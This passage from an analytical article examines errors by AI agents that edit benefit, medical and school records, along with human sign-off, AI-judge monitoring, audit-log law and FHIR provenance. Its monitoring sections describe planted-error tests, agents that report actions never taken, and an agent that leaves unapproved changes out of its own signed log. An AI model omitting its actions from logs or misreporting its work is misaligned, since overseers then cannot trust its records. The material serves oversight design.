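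An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Clerks' mistakes are usually scattered, but an agent that misreads one large employer's pay stubs may do so for everyone who works there. If this affects 250 households out of 50,000, the error rate rises by only half a percentage point, and a random check of 1,000 cases would include about five of those households. The agency's average accuracy could still improve even though all 250 households got the wrong benefit. A good test therefore shows how serious the errors are, whom they affect and whether they share a cause.

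### What one misread pay stub can do

Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to update the income of a mother with a three-year-old child. She earns $600 every two weeks. SNAP uses monthly income, which states commonly calculate by multiplying two weeks' pay by 2.15 or one week's pay by 4.3. Her monthly income is $600 × 2.15 = $1,290. But the agent selects "weekly" as the pay frequency, so the system calculates $600 × 4.3 = $2,580.

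The agent copied the dollar amount correctly, so anyone who compares only the $600 with the pay stub will find a match. A check for impossible values won't catch the error either, since many people earn $2,580 a month.

For most households, the federal limit on gross income is 130% of the poverty line. That comes to about $2,340 a month for two people in most of the country. The mother is more than $1,000 below the limit, but the wrong figure puts her $240 above it. If she has no childcare or high housing costs to deduct, the loss under the amounts in force until September 2026 works out as follows:

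1. Her income of $1,290, less 20% for earned income, is $1,032.
2. A standard deduction of $209 leaves $823.
3. The programme expects her to spend 30% of that on food, or $247.
4. The maximum benefit for two people is $546, so she should get $546 − $247 = $299 a month.

In a state that applies the federal limit, she would lose all $299. Many states have higher limits, some as high as 200% of the poverty line, and would keep her case open, but the formula would reduce her benefit to the minimum, about $24. The cut may be harder to spot than a closed case, because the system would still list her as receiving benefits.

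The error can then spread to other programmes, because some states use one computer system for both SNAP and Medicaid. In states that have expanded Medicaid, the income limit for most adults is 138% of the poverty line, or just under $2,500 a month for two people. If the system reuses the wrong income, the mother could lose her health cover too. Her child would probably keep theirs, because the limits for children are usually higher. A child who stays on Medicaid automatically meets the income test for WIC, a food programme for young children and for women during and after pregnancy, even without SNAP.

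Meanwhile, the agency sends her a notice saying that her income is too high. If an AI tool drafts the notice, it may explain the wrong figure clearly. A second agent might then summarise the case for a new caseworker as "Household over income, monthly earnings $2,580." The income field, the notice and the summary now agree, so they look like three pieces of evidence, although all three come from the same misread pay stub.

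The mistake could harm her again when she reapplies. She truthfully reports $1,290, but the agent's wrong entry shows that she earned twice as much a few months ago. A program that compares applications with earlier records might then flag her for hiding income.

Errors in medical records can spread in a similar way. An invented aspirin allergy can trigger a warning whenever a doctor tries to prescribe aspirin, and each doctor who copies the allergy into a new note makes it look better established. Copying is already common without agents. Fox and colleagues cite a study that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive notes in hospital records. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that an agent can also amplify a small early error through its own repeated actions, for example by using the wrong patient's file for every later step.

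A later agent that reopened the pay stub would have a good chance of noticing the dates, but many agents will read only the income field or the summary because that is quicker and cheaper. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) found that leading agents still had difficulty with exhaustive audits of data quality, even though checking was the task.

The opposite mistake does harm more slowly. If the mother earned $600 a week and the agent entered it as pay for two weeks, she would receive too much in SNAP benefits. She might not notice, or might assume the agency was right. SNAP rules generally require states to reclaim overpayments even when the agency caused them, so she could owe hundreds of dollars that she had already spent on food.

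Someone who spots the error can change "weekly" to "every two weeks" in a few seconds. That corrects the income field, but it may not restart her Medicaid, withdraw the letter or change the summary. The agency has to know where the wrong figure was used before it can fix those too.

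## What staff review catches

A caseworker who compared the dates on the mother's pay stub with the agent's entry would have stopped the mistake before it harmed her. Sign-off relies on such comparisons. The reviewer has to see the proposed value next to its source, know enough to recognise a wrong one, have time to look, and be free to reject the change. If any of these is missing, the reviewer can still click "approve", and the entry will look as if someone had checked it.

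### How many errors get through

The number of wrong entries left after review is

N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of edits, p is the share of edits that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong edits that reviewers catch. Suppose an agency's agent proposes 200,000 edits a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That makes 1,000 errors. If reviewers catch 80%, 200 wrong entries reach the system of record.

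In the formula, c depends on the other two numbers. Reading each of the 200,000 edits for 30 seconds takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one employee's working year. If the number of edits doubles and the staff stays the same, reviewers have 15 seconds for each edit, and c will probably fall.

The share of errors that reviewers catch tends to fall as errors become rarer. A reviewer who checks 40 edits a day sees, on average, one error a week if 0.5% of edits are wrong, and one every five weeks if 0.1% are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Reading records is a different task, but reviewers also go through long runs of items with nothing to find.

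In this table, the values of c after the first row are assumptions:

| Situation | N | p | c | Wrong entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 200 |
| Twice the edits, same staff | 400,000 | 0.5% | 60% | 800 |
| Better agent, less attentive staff | 200,000 | 0.1% | 40% | 120 |
| Better agent, staff approve everything | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 200 |

In the last row, an agent five times as accurate leaves the public no better off, because staff have stopped checking.

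An agency can't work out c, the share of errors its staff catch, from its approval rate. If 0.5% of edits contain errors, a perfect reviewer approves 995 of every 1,000, and one who never looks approves all 1,000. A better method is to plant known errors in the review queue, count how many staff reject, and make sure the software removes the rest before they reach a real file. With 100 planted errors, the agency would know c to within about eight percentage points.

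### How closely staff read drafts

The most encouraging figure comes from dictation software, where human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to the review article *For the record*. That implies a c of about 88%. But errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to look for them. Misheard words are also easier to notice because they often make a sentence absurd, while language models write fluent sentences even when the facts are wrong.

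*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The doctors rated 356 drafts and found that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have had one. The study doesn't show how many of these errors the doctors fixed. Among the 960 notes with editing data, the doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged.

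The doctors may have read the notes they left unedited, since they had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated. The variation between doctors is more worrying. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, and patients can't tell which kind of reviewer they have. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) examined a separate group of 207 clinicians and identified only four who accepted drafts almost unchanged.

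When clinicians do edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly change the substance. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Of these, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 27.3% involved medication, and 7.2% involved language and style. In one correction, a clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. The sample included only edited notes, so the study can't show what clinicians miss.

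Staff may be better at adding to a draft than at removing things from it. Across 248 notes in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. The drafts may have contained very little invented text to delete, or doctors may have typed in what they remembered was missing and passed over invented sentences that sounded plausible.

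Clinicians seem to avoid the worst drafts when they have a choice. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the replies clinicians used, compared with 0.69 in the comparison group. Clinicians can ignore a draft and write their own message, but a caseworker with a queue of proposed changes has to deal with each one.

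Careful review also takes up the time that the agent saves. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half for 20 patients. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians judged AI reports about as good as their own and changed only around 8% of the content, but reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything, which the study calls an "accountability paradox". A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that AI drafts could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). An institution that bought an agent to save time therefore has a reason not to ask how thoroughly staff check its work.

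Most of the evidence on caseworkers concerns advice rather than edits to records. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested caseworkers at nonprofits on the rules of programmes such as SNAP, with chatbot suggestions whose accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. Without the chatbot, the caseworkers got 49% of the answers right. A related evaluation, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, found that a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, most of all in difficult cases. That is good for clients, but it weakens the case for relying on caseworkers' sign-off, because someone who would get half the answers wrong alone is a poor check on software that gets most of them right. Caseworkers might do much better at reviewing income copied from a pay stub, since copying it is easier than interpreting eligibility rules.

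### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny, even when one's own judgment would have been correct. It directly reduces c.

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The errors were too frequent for rarity to explain why the readers went along with them. However, interpreting a mammogram leaves more room for disagreement than checking a date of birth.

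Training may not be enough to keep reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than the others, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A newsletter by Patel gives the two groups' averages as 73.3% and 84.9%.

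Other trials found little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI made doctors more accurate overall, and adopting its mistakes caused strictly defined harm in only 0.2% of observations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* detected no systematic difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't, which suggests that they weren't just copying its assessments. These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment, because harm can be rare either when people reject bad advice or when the advice is rarely bad, and a low overall rate doesn't show which. Only c matters for someone whose record contains the rare error.

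People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and explanations don't reliably help, according to the review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Showing staff the scanned pay stub beside the proposed income should therefore work better than explaining why the agent chose that figure.

An agent can also leave a field blank when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were 63% accurate alone, 53% with the AI's predictions, and 62% when the AI withheld some of them. But withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more conditions overall. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

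### Software as a second reader

A second AI model can check every edit without getting bored. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), a study from November, measured how well this works. Ghafouri took agents' runs that had passed two sets of checks on MedAgentBench's short tasks, added some scripted correct runs, and planted one error in each of 416 copies. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately, without being told which was which. A program with fixed rules also checked both versions.

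| Planted error | Caught by the rule checker | Caught by most of the AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Required lab check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported but never taken | 100% | 90% |
| Lab result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 35% |
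| All 416 errors | 71% | 87% |

The rules and the judges' majority together caught 97%. They miss different errors, so an institution should use both. Adding more AI judges helps less because their mistakes overlap. MedGemma, a medical model, did worse than the general model of the same size and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. Misreported values were hard to catch because the judges sometimes passed a value even after writing that it contradicted the chart. This happened in nine of 40 sampled wrong "safe" verdicts.

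The judges' performance depended most on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from faulty ones. They did far better when they saw the agent's actions and the database's replies. Human reviewers face the same limit. If an agent skips a lab check but its final message is the same as if it had done the check, no one can detect the omission from that message. Reviewers whose sign-off screen shows only the agent's summary will therefore catch none of these errors (c = 0), however conscientious they are.

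According to Ghafouri's summary, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion study to the audit of three AI scribes, found that AI judges could detect added or altered content in notes but were close to guessing when something was missing.

Rare errors also cause trouble for software, because false alarms can outnumber real ones. One of the two best judges caught 85% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct runs. Applied to the agency with 200,000 edits and 1,000 errors, those rates would produce 850 justified warnings and about 5,970 false ones. Only one warning in eight would be real, and staff might soon dismiss them by habit. But staff would have 6,820 entries to read instead of 200,000, and could spend almost 15 minutes on each in the same 1,670 hours. The software would miss the other 150 errors, so the agency would still need some other check on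 the unflagged entries. The test used short tasks on one simulated system, and the rates on a real benefit system could be quite different.

### What the law expects from a reviewer

In Europe, whether a decision is lawful can depend on human review. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing a benefit or dismissing a worker would qualify. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. To stay outside the article, an institution has to show that a human made the decision. European regulators' guidelines rule out token reviews. They require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the outcome and who considers all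 the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would be left without protection, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would owe them nothing under Article 22.

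If an agent rates a benefit applicant as probably ineligible and caseworkers almost always follow its ratings, the rating could itself be the decision under the court's reasoning. Article 22 would then apply even though a caseworker signed off. The ruling applies less clearly to an income figure that the agent copied, because the agent has not assessed the person. But the figure can decide the case just as completely, and the court has not settled when copying becomes deciding.

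The EU's AI Act addresses the reviewer's working conditions more directly. Vendors must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding the output and staying aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Institutions must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and they set no minimum for c. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the Act also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when a human and an AI system reach a decision together.

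Texas has had a narrower rule in force since September 2025. Senate Bill 1188 lets health practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. Checking only a sample would not meet this condition. But the condition applies to diagnostic use, so an AI scribe that only writes up a visit may not be covered.

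Doctors in Ontario received guidelines to check scribes' notes, but they didn't have to confirm that they had. After finding mistakes from all 20 approved scribes, the Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors build in a control requiring users to formally confirm that they have reviewed the note. Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation but promised only to explore with vendors whether mandatory confirmation was feasible in future purchases. A tick box would make it clear who was responsible for each note, but it wouldn't show that the doctor had read the note, and ticking it may become a reflex after a few hundred notes.

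### Who the signature protects

Critics of sign-off say it mainly shifts blame. The institution sets the number of edits per hour and the vendor designs the screen, but the caseworker gets the reprimand. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. The studies of automation bias support this criticism. If trained physicians follow bad advice under test conditions, a caseworker with 30 seconds per edit will surely do so too, and blaming each error on carelessness won't prevent it.

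Defenders reply that a named reviewer is the only party who both knows the case and has a duty to get the record right. The vendor has never met the patient. The patient knows the facts but has no duty to check the chart, and usually doesn't see the draft. If nobody has to sign, everyone can assume that someone else checked it. *Scaling Up* (2026), a Canadian health policy report from the C.D. Howe Institute, similarly concludes that human review remains necessary given the error rates of current scribes.

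The reply is convincing for a doctor who signs a note the afternoon of the visit, because the doctor can remember that the patient never mentioned aspirin. It is much less convincing for a caseworker who knows only what the screen shows and releases changes that an agent prepared overnight from scanned documents. Sign-off therefore deserves the weight that laws give it where the reviewer has independent knowledge, enough time, and no penalty for rejecting proposals. Elsewhere it mostly identifies someone to blame, and an institution should not count it as protection for the record subject before measuring c.

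### Sampling, double entry and delay

Reviewers could check a random sample thoroughly instead of skimming every edit. If they examine 2,000 of the 200,000 edits, they should find about ten errors, which gives the agency a rough estimate of p. About 990 errors would remain outside the sample. Sampling is a good way to detect a faulty agent, but it does almost nothing for people whose entries weren't sampled, unless the errors share a cause and the agency searches for the rest.

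Double entry protects individuals better. The caseworker reads the pay stub and types the amount and pay frequency without seeing the agent's version, and the system saves the change only if the two match. The caseworker has no suggestion to defer to, which leaves little room for automation bias. Suppose 20,000 of the edits involve high-stakes fields, and the agent gets 0.5% of them wrong and the caseworker 1%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same entry about once, compared with 100 errors from the agent alone. Staff would have to resolve roughly 300 mismatches. The errors won't be fully independent, because both can misread a blurred stub. A second agent would be cheaper than the caseworker, but two copies of the same model are likely to misread the same stub in the same way.

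The agent saves no typing on fields that require double entry. Double entry still seems worthwhile for income, final grades and drug allergies, but using it for every phone number would be a waste. The EU's AI Act already has a stricter version for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. At least two people must generally verify a match separately before an institution acts on it.

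A third option is to save the entry but delay its consequences. If a new income figure would cut a household's food benefit, the system could hold the cut for ten days and tell the household what figure it has recorded. The mother would see "$2,580 a month" and know at once that it was wrong, with more certainty than anyone reviewing the pay stub could have. The delay should apply only to changes that hurt the person, because a household whose income has fallen needs the larger payment now. A delay doesn't work for an urgent drug order, and in other cases it helps only if the notice arrives, makes sense to the reader and leaves enough time to answer.

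## What the audit trail must show

When a household disputes an income figure, or a patient denies having had diabetes, someone has to reconstruct how the entry got there. A caseworker who approved 300 changes last week will not remember a particular one, and an agent has no memory of a finished task unless the software around it saves a record. The institution has to rely on its audit log and any provenance record attached to the entry.

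An investigator needs to know what changed, what the earlier value was, which agent and model version made the change, who asked for it, what evidence the agent used and who approved the result. The table applies these questions to the mother whose two-weekly pay an agent entered as weekly.

| Question | Typical log, if the agent used the caseworker's account | Log that would settle the dispute |
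|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Income section | Pay frequency |
| From what value? | Blank | "Every two weeks", now "weekly" |
| What made the change? | Caseworker 114 | Benefits agent, with its release and model version |
| Who asked for it? | Caseworker 114 | Caseworker 114, "update income from new pay stub" |
| On what evidence? | Blank | The pay stub scanned on March 3 |
| Who approved it? | Caseworker 114 | Caseworker 114, who saw "weekly, $2,580 a month" |

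Each gap in the audit trail makes a different repair harder. If the old value is missing, the agency can't simply restore it. Without the pay stub, nobody can tell whether the agent misread it or the employer printed it wrongly. Recording the model version mostly helps other people, because if one release misreads a large employer's pay stubs, the agency needs to find every household whose records that release edited.

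### One name for two actors

The log in the middle column correctly shows that the change came from the caseworker's account, but it is misleading about who made the change. A nurse may have to answer for an allergy that an agent entered under her login. A nurse who typed a false entry herself can also blame the agent, and no one could disprove her claim from the log.

Shared accounts also hide which other edits the agent made. If it made 40 of the 900 entries under a teacher's name this term, a school that discovers a fault has to check all 900. Speed can reveal an agent that makes hundreds of edits in ten minutes, but not one that makes two a day.

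Delegated access with both names on the token solves this problem if the system of record saves both names. Even then, the evidence may be in several unlinked places. The database logs the new value, the agent's software logs the tool calls, and the vendor may hold the model's inputs.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe this failure in a system they deployed at a US consumer lender, where agents checked applicants' identities and recommended whether to accept them. The logs of the agents' tool calls were good enough for debugging. But internal audit, rather than a security test, found that the logs didn't include the case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find the documents and policy checks behind the rejection.

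The lender fixed this by including the case number in every tool call, so auditors could reconstruct the whole chain from that number alone. It also began recording the version of each policy document the agents used, after an outdated policy had led them to demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. A benefit office would also need to record policy versions, because an agent can copy an income correctly and then apply last year's limit. Guda and colleagues are consultants reporting on one project of their own, but the missing case number is an ordinary mistake that could happen in any sector.

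### What the law makes institutions record

The 1973 committee wanted organisations to record every access to and use of personal data. The American laws that followed mostly require only a record of disclosures, when an organisation gives the data to someone else. Such a record can show that a school sent a transcript to an employer, but not that somebody changed a B to an F the day before.

| Law | What institutions must record | Edits? |
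|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems with electronic health information | Yes, in general terms |
| HIPAA accounting | Some disclosures | No |
| US health software certification | Actions on health information | Yes |
| FERPA | Requests for access and disclosures, but not those involving school officials | No |
| Privacy Act | Most disclosures outside the agency | No |
| EU AI Act | Events in high-risk AI systems | Probably, but the Act doesn't list them |

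HIPAA comes closest to a general duty to log edits. Its Security Rule requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information, and to review those records regularly. It also requires a unique name or number for each user, but this does little to identify an agent that uses a nurse's login. The rule doesn't specify what a log entry must contain, so a hospital could comply without saving the old value or the model version.

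HIPAA gives patients a right to an accounting of disclosures over the past six years. The accounting leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and operations, the purposes for which a hospital would normally send data to an agent's vendor. A 2009 law called for including these disclosures when they go through an electronic record, but the health department never finalized the rule it proposed in 2011 to carry this out.

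Recent changes to HIPAA have done little to strengthen logging requirements. In January 2025, the health department proposed a stricter Security Rule with more detailed logging duties. It has since delayed the expected final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The main Privacy Rule changes from November concern patients' access to their records and sharing with social services, according to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026).

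**Software certification** is more specific. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs a certification programme for chart software. The programme is voluntary, but some Medicare payment rules require hospitals to use certified products. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025) requires that the software be unable to change, overwrite or delete its audit log, and that it can detect whether someone has altered the log. For the log's contents, ONC's *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information* refers to a 2018 industry standard, which includes the user and the type of action. The standard predates AI agents and doesn't require a model version or a prompt.

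ONC nearly dropped these requirements in 2026. Its February presentation, *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), listed the criteria for tamper resistance and audit reports among those it planned to remove, along with access control and data integrity. The final rule of October 26 cut 14 criteria and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC had originally planned to cut 34 of 60, and the final rule keeps every privacy and security requirement, according to the investment newsletter Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*. The rule also drops the requirement for AI model cards, which describe how a developer built and tested a model.

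In the introduction to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it plans to favour interfaces that let outside software do more than read a chart, and it mentions the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use. This makes the logging criteria more important, because more software will be able to write to charts while the required log still identifies whoever made a change only as a user.

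FERPA requires schools to record who requested or received a student's data and what legitimate interest they had, and to keep that list as long as they keep the education record. The duty doesn't apply when the recipient is a school official, and a vendor can qualify as one. A school can therefore give an agent's vendor access to every file in the district without recording it on any student's list. FERPA also doesn't require schools to log grade changes, though Instructure built Canvas to do so.

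The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to record the date, nature, purpose and recipient of each disclosure, and keep this accounting for at least five years or the life of the record, whichever is longer. Agencies don't have to record disclosures to their own employees who need the file for their work, or those required by the Freedom of Information Act. If an employee's AI agent lowers a performance rating and nobody outside the agency sees the file, the accounting won't include the change.

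**The EU AI Act** covers the AI system itself. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked and detect risks. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, such as the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for an agent that proposes grades or assesses benefit claims.

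Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the institution. Other laws may require longer. Six months is short, since a lawsuit like the one involving the dismissed health workers can last for years. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, these start in December 2027 at the earliest and may never cover ordinary medical charting.

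### A label on the entry

A log usually stays in the system that created it, so when a hospital sends a diagnosis to another hospital, the second one has no access to the first one's log. HL7, the organisation that publishes the FHIR health data standard described earlier, addresses this in its guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* by attaching the information to the entry itself. The guide has two parts, a short label and a longer provenance record.

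The label is the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), placed in a field near the top of the entry. Every entry that AI has produced or changed must include it, even if AI supplied only one element. In August 2026, developers could still use the provenance record alone. HL7 has since made the label compulsory so that software can check one field instead of searching for a provenance record each time.

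A second label can mark the exact element that AI supplied. In one of HL7's examples, a diagnostic report carries the general label, and its coded conclusion, a bloodstream infection, has its own. A reader can see that AI supplied the conclusion but not the rest of the report, and another program can use the test results and ignore the conclusion.

The label is deliberately crude. It doesn't show which model was used, how much AI contributed or whether a doctor checked the result. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a project member, distinguishes data that AI wrote, data that AI recommended and a human approved, and data that a human wrote with some AI help. All three can get the same label. HL7 also defines AI broadly enough to include fairly simple algorithms. If most of a chart carries the label, doctors may stop noticing it.

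### The provenance record

The details go in a separate provenance record, which points back to the entry. This simplified and invented example belongs to a drug order:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": "MedicationRequest/88121",
  "occurred": "2026-11-30T14:02:00Z",
  "reason": "AIAST",
  "agent": [
    { "type": "author",   "who": "Device/chart-agent-7" },
    { "type": "verifier", "who": "Practitioner/311" }
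  ],
  "entity": [
    "DocumentReference/discharge-letter",
    "DocumentReference/prompt-560"
  ]
}
```

- `target` is the entry that the agent created or changed. It can also point to one element.
- `occurred` is when this happened.
- `agent` lists everyone and everything involved. HL7 treats the AI system as a device, with a manufacturer and version, and the doctor who checked the order as the verifier.
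- `entity` lists the inputs, such as documents, test results and the prompt. It can also include a model card.

This covers most of an investigator's questions. The earlier value has to come from the database's version history, if the database keeps one.

The record is also useful when nobody has complained yet. Suppose a hospital learns that one AI system has been misreading lab reports. It can send the server this query:

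```
GET /Provenance?agent=Device/TheAI
```

The server returns every provenance record that lists that system, and each one leads to an entry that staff can review. The hospital can search for a bad input in the same way, for example to find everything that agents wrote after reading a letter with hidden instructions. HL7 points out that the results are only candidates for review, and many may be correct. The query works best if the hospital registers each new model or prompt as a new device. Otherwise, the results will mix the faulty version's entries with those of every other version.

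Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) describes software used in two German practices with about ten doctors. The software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details, has a language model suggest entries, and saves them with provenance once the doctor approves. The developer, Malte Sussdorff, was adding an "AI assisted" mark beside each affected field, which a doctor could click to see the details.

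The guide's biggest weakness is that it makes the provenance record optional. Without one, the label still shows that AI was involved, but a query for a faulty model's entries finds nothing. A hospital that wants to be able to recall a model's entries has to require the record in its own rules or its vendor contract.

HL7's guide also leaves audit events undefined, so it gives hospitals no common format for them. Audit events contain different information from provenance records. If an agent searches a patient's entire history and uses two test results, the provenance record lists those two results. Only an audit log would show that the agent had also opened the psychiatric notes, or that the server had denied it access to something.

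The guide also doesn't explain how to link models that work in a chain. For example, a voice agent may use one model to transcribe a call, a second to extract facts and a third to fill in a form. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript separately with its own provenance, so that a reviewer can tell whether an error in the doctor's words came from the transcription or a later step.

The system that makes an entry also labels any AI involvement, and HL7 provides no way to detect a missing label. An agent that clicks through the screen under a nurse's login will probably leave no label. HL7's guide is still a trial-use version and covers only data in FHIR. But the basic design isn't specific to medicine. A gradebook could mark a score that an agent proposed and store the rubric, the essay's version and the name of the teacher who approved the score.

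### Keeping the first draft

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, covers official police reports written wholly or partly with AI. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the draft.

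A defence lawyer can use the draft to compare the software's words with the officer's. If the report says that a suspect "reached for his waistband", the draft shows whether the officer added the phrase or left it in after the software wrote it. Before the law existed, Axon's Draft One, which writes reports from body-camera audio, didn't save the original draft.

The same rule would suit medical notes. A clinic that kept the scribe's draft beside the signed note could see whether the doctor had removed an invented allergy or added it. It could also measure how often doctors correct serious errors, which the studies of editing mostly couldn't do. For a benefit case, the first draft may be only the proposed amount and pay frequency, so it would be easy to keep.

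One objection to keeping drafts is that they contain errors the reviewer rightly removed, which a lawyer or another agent could later treat as facts. California addresses this by not counting a draft as the officer's statement. Hospitals would need a similar rule and should keep drafts out of the chart that other software reads. The California law's minimum audit trail doesn't include the model version, so a department could know which program wrote a report without knowing which update caused an error.

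### Why the agent's own log is not enough

An agency might claim that a caseworker approves every change its agent makes, and offer the agent's log as proof. The log has digital signatures, and each entry contains a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the previous entry, so if somebody edits an old entry, the hashes no longer match. This is good evidence that the entries in the log are genuine, but it doesn't show that the log contains every change the agent made.

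Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether all of an agent's changes were approved. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent makes two approved changes and logs both. In the second, it also makes a third, unapproved change and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, and all the signatures are valid in both, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Since "every change was approved" is true in the first history and false in the second, the auditor can only call the claim undecidable.

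The claim that every change was approved is easier to disprove than to support. An auditor can disprove it with one change that definitely happened and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. To support it, the auditor needs a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes, and that would reveal any change they left out.

Zhao gives an example with invented records from a firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail server lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which without another record. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log an agent's software kept of its own activity. A chain of hashes revealed none of them,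 while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

The approval also needs independent evidence. An agent's chat window may show that a caseworker clicked "yes", but the agent's software wrote that record, and the caseworker may have been agreeing to update the income in general. Zhao proposes that a separate server record the approval and the exact values it covers. In the mother's case, those values would be "weekly" and $2,580. That record still wouldn't show that the caseworker understood the figure.

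For most institutions, the system of record is the obvious second source to check against the agent's log. It records every change it receives, whether made through its programming interface or on screen. A school can compare the gradebook's log with the agent's each night. A grade that appears only in the gradebook suggests that the agent's log is missing an entry or that a person used the agent's account. If the grade is only in the agent's log, that suggests the agent reported a change it never made.

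Zhao's proofs assume an idealised model in which the independent source is always accurate and the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real agents. But the central argument depends very little on the model or on such tests, because a log can't prove that an event didn't happen if whoever wrote the log could have left it out.

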